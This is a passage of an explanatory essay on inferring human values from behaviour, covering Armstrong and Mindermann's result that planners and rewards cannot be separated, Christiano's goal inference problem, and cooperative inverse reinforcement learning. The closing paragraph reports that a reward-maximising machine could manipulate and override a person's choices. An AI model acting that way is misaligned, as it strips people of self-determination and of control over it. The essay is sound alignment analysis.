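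Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, because each has a trivial component. But another pair uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner with R_π in the other half, which spreads the complexity between the two components without making either more sensible. In an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method of penalising complicated models, though he thinks those methods would probably fail too.

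Studying many people who share one planner but have different goals can rule out some planners but not others. Suppose ten agents on the grid head for ten different cells. The indifferent planner no longer fits, because it would give all ten the same policy. The greedy planner still fits, because the ten rewards that restate the policies can share a single copy of the path-finding code. A planner that always picks the worst path fits equally well if each goal is reversed. Shared structure makes it easier to predict an eleventh agent, but it doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake.

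### Are competent people more likely than incompetent ones?

Veedrac, a reader of Armstrong's posts, objected that the argument compares abstract pairs instead of physical people. Even if two minus signs add no complexity to an abstract pair, a person who competently pursues a good outcome might be simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome and systematically fails.

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong answers that there is only one physical person, and that "has preferences R" is an interpretation of that person. This builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something, such as a chess program, as a rational agent in order to predict it. A preference stance is meant to find out what would satisfy the person, so successful prediction doesn't show that it is right. The sensible interpretation feels simple because people's shared capacity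 for empathy supplies it automatically. Similarly, "Thor is angry" feels like a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, although it would be far harder to program.

This explains the intuition, but Veedrac's objection still contains a useful idea, because evolution is unlikely to produce creatures that reliably defeat their own goals. A comment on *Reward learning summary* turns a similar idea into a prior that assigns higher probability to planners that would earn more reward, on average, across randomly chosen reward functions.

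Suppose one of the two rooms is worth 1 and the other 0, either room may be the good one, and the agent may start in either. A planner that picks the best policy scores 9.5 on average, one that always heads for B scores 5, and one that picks the worst policy scores 0.5. If a planner's prior probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the best planner is about 90 times as probable as the one that always heads for B and about 8,100 times as probable as the worst.

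This solves the problem of the twin. However, the highest-scoring planner never makes a mistake, and it can fit any behaviour because every policy is optimal for some reward. The more strongly the prior favours competence, the more of a person's mistakes the learner will count as things the person wanted. Someone has to choose the strength of the prior, and the person's behaviour does not show which choice is right.

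### How a short goal can still be useful

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a goal can be far shorter to describe than the actions that serve it, because that comparison held the planner fixed. On the grid, the learner already had a shortest-path planner and a map, and only had to find the goal cell.

A short reward is much weaker evidence of the goal when the planner can vary too, as the indifferent planner with its reward of zero shows. A preference for simplicity may help a learner discover that all the behaviour on the grid is directed towards or away from one cell. But "reach this cell" and "avoid this cell" are equally short, so the learner can't tell which is the goal without knowing the planner.

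### Christiano's argument

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems, by considering the easiest version of the problem. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

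Accuracy, the usual standard for a good model, doesn't help separate goals from mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of an expert performs exactly as well as the expert. To do better, a machine has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to drop, and this information comes entirely from the model of the expert's mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". Describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is probably no easier than modelling their behaviour completely. A search for whatever the brain is "really" optimising might only find something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

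Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally. He sees the problem arising in tasks like designing a city or running a company, whose consequences spread much further. The taxi and Google Maps studies in earlier sections fit this view. They succeeded by modelling people as planners who make random errors, but the researchers could check predicted routes against real ones. Nobody has a comparable record of what people would have wanted from a city.

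### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observation. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The methods in the previous section that handle imperfect demonstrators all rely on such assumptions, for instance that a person discounts hyperbolically or falls short of the optimum by at most a stated amount.

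In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Because such an agent can fail in understandable ways, an observer can infer its goal even from actions that never reach it, and could step in to help. The observer can recognise those actions as failures because it assumes the agent plans in this way.

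People disagree about how many assumptions are necessary. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argues that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich. The reader says it would be absurd to conclude that they really wanted to be stabbed, and that each example like this rules out a large share of the bad rewards.

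Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward is easy to exclude. Separating a goal from its exact opposite takes one bit of information, such as the assumption that the person does better than chance. But many other wrong rewards are simpler than the right one, and Armstrong expects that anyone who added enough constraints to exclude them all would end up writing the right reward by hand. The reader had not specified the constraints in enough detail to test this.

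Even the assumption that people do better than chance at achieving their goals can fail. Shah imagines that, for reasons nobody yet understands, people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the assumption would infer that people want that future.

### Speech and the inside of the head

Asking people what they want helps separate their goals from their mistakes only if the observer assumes that people usually try to report their preferences and are reasonably good at it. Without that assumption, someone's statement that they wish they exercised more doesn't settle whether their evenings on the sofa are a preference or a weakness, because the complete policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes everything a person would say. The assumption is mild in most conversations, though the order of questions in a survey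 can change people's answers about their own values.

Feedback also depends on what the evaluator believes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling an evaluator's beliefs about what an AI system did to interpret the evaluator's feedback. For example, an evaluator may praise a program in the false belief that it passed its tests. A learner that accounts for this belief can infer that the evaluator values passing the tests, rather than that they approve of the failing program.

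The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and not from Bob's behaviour, and that she calls when she expects to win, we could tell that she wanted money.

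We might be able to learn this from a computer program's variable names, if they mean what they appear to mean. With a brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Watching Alice play other games would help in practice, but only because we already assume a lot about how people play.

Knowing exactly how an agent works can still leave its goal uncertain. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips it back. Even though we know the agent's whole algorithm, we would infer a different reward depending on whether the switch forces it to act against its wishes, frees it from a constraint that had kept it from the second button, or changes which button it enjoys.

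Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that explicit representations of value or reward in the brain are only part of a person's values. Butlin points out in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people value things in several ways, and someone has to decide which of them an AI system should learn. Brain data could show that a person craves a cigarette and wants to stop smoking, without showing which desire the system should serve.

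### When the person knows the machine is learning

So far, the machine has watched a person who wasn't trying to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it.

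In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the best choice for someone working alone is two staples, worth 1.02 compared with 1 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will probably make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that the person values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. A person who knows the robot is learning should therefore sometimes choose an action that would be a mistake without the robot.

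The game makes behaviour more informative, but it also requires the robot to make an assumption about the planner, that the person is trying to teach and roughly how. If the robot treats one paperclip and one staple as an ordinary demonstration, or if the person is a poor teacher, it may draw the wrong conclusion.

The robot also doesn't need to identify the true reward before it acts. In a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, researchers distinguish a robot that acts while uncertain about the reward from one that is certain of it. If behaviour can't identify the reward, a Bayesian learner stays uncertain however much it observes, which could make it more willing to ask questions or accept correction. But uncertainty alone is not enough. If the robot gives equal probability to a reward and its opposite, every policy has an expected value of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one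 action to another. Asking a question wouldn't help, because the answer would fit both explanations equally well.

Finding the right reward and planner would create a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, a machine that maximises the person's true reward can increase that reward by overriding the person's choices, for example by manipulating them into acting as a perfect maximiser would. The person may well object, but Armstrong and Mindermann's model has no term for self-determination, so the objection counts only if the reward already includes self-determination.
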